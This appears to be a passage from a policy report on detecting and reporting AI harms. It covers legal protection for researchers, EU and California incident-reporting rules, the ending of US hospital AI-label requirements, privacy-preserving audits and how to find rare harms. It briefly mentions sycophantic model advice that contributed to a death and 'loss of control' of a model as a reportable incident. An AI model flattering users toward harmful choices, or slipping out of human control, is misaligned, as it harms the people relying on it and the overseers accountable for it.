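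Legal protection for people who look for such flaws is patchy in the United States. A developer can close the account of someone who breaks its terms of use, and researchers worry about lawsuits under anti-hacking and copyright law. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it may not cover research on bias. In October 2024 the US government refused to exempt research on AI bias and other harmful outputs from a copyright rule against bypassing technical protections. The next three-year review of exemptions is due in 2027. Longpre and colleagues ask developers to promise not to punish good-faith research that follows agreed rules.

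Some developers and deployers must report serious incidents to a government.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights | Without undue delay; the voluntary Code sets 2 to 15 days for a first report | Applies, with fines possible since August |
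| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The same kinds of harm | 2 to 15 days | Little effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | A short list of critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model that causes injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | In force since January |

California's law covers only the most advanced models, so it would not have applied to the welfare or hospital cases. It requires the state to accept reports from the public and protects employees who report serious dangers. The EU's definition is broader and includes harm that a model causes indirectly. Sycophantic advice that contributed to a death could therefore count, but the developer would first have to learn of the death and the model's role in it.

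### What US hospitals must be told

Since January 2025, US federal rules have required developers of certified health-record software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its purpose, funding, training data, known risks, test results and monitoring plans. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which runs the certification programme, says in its *HTI-1 Final Rule* that certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals.

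That duty ends on 28 December 2026. ONC proposed dropping it in December 2025, as part of a plan to remove 34 of the programme's 60 requirements. The California Attorney General (2026) responded in a letter comparing the 31 facts to a nutrition label. In the final rule, which GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* dates to 28 October, ONC removed only 14 requirements but still dropped this duty. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers also no longer have to show that they manage these tools' risks.

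ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels, that compliance discouraged investment, and that other federal rules already cover safety and discrimination. Clinicians probably did rarely open them, but Nonalgorithmic notes that some objectors said the labels were really for the staff who buy and check software. Many predictive tools also fall outside federal review of medical devices. The $1.55 billion in expected savings comes from the whole rule, so it doesn't measure what the labels cost.

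The Epic case suggests that such a label can help by giving researchers a specific claim to test. Reading Epic's information sheet would not have protected anyone, because the model didn't reach the stated accuracy at Michigan. From 28 December, a hospital that wants the same facts will have to demand them in its contract, and again when the model changes. Large hospitals can probably insist on this and run their own tests, but small ones may lack both the bargaining power and the staff.

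### Privacy and the search for harm

Records that reveal a system's harms can also harm people if they leak. Rotterdam's system used hundreds of details about each welfare recipient, including mental health history, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*. The public learned about the model's bias partly because officials released more than they intended. A city could give outsiders much of the same ability to find bias by letting them run tests on the city's computers, without copying anyone's records.

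The 2026 sepsis study shows that this can work across organisations. Each health system analysed its own patients using the same definitions, and the researchers combined only the results, so no patient data passed between the systems. The method suits questions that the participants can define in advance. It is less helpful when investigators need to read individual cases to work out what went wrong, as Anthropic's engineers did when looking for faults in Claude.

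Some harms appear only after a deployer has deleted its traces. To find these harms, the deployer can keep a smaller record of the case number, model version, decision and outcome for longer than it keeps the full text. Data on group membership, such as race, needs tighter protection, but without it researchers could not have measured the racial bias in the health-cost algorithm.

For the service desk, complaints may be the best way to find rare harms. If one message in 10,000 leads to serious harm, the company must track the outcomes of about 30,000 messages to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. At 2,000 messages a month, that takes 15 months. A customer whose account a thief has emptied will probably complain much sooner. The company can then look up that message, the version that routed it and similar messages.
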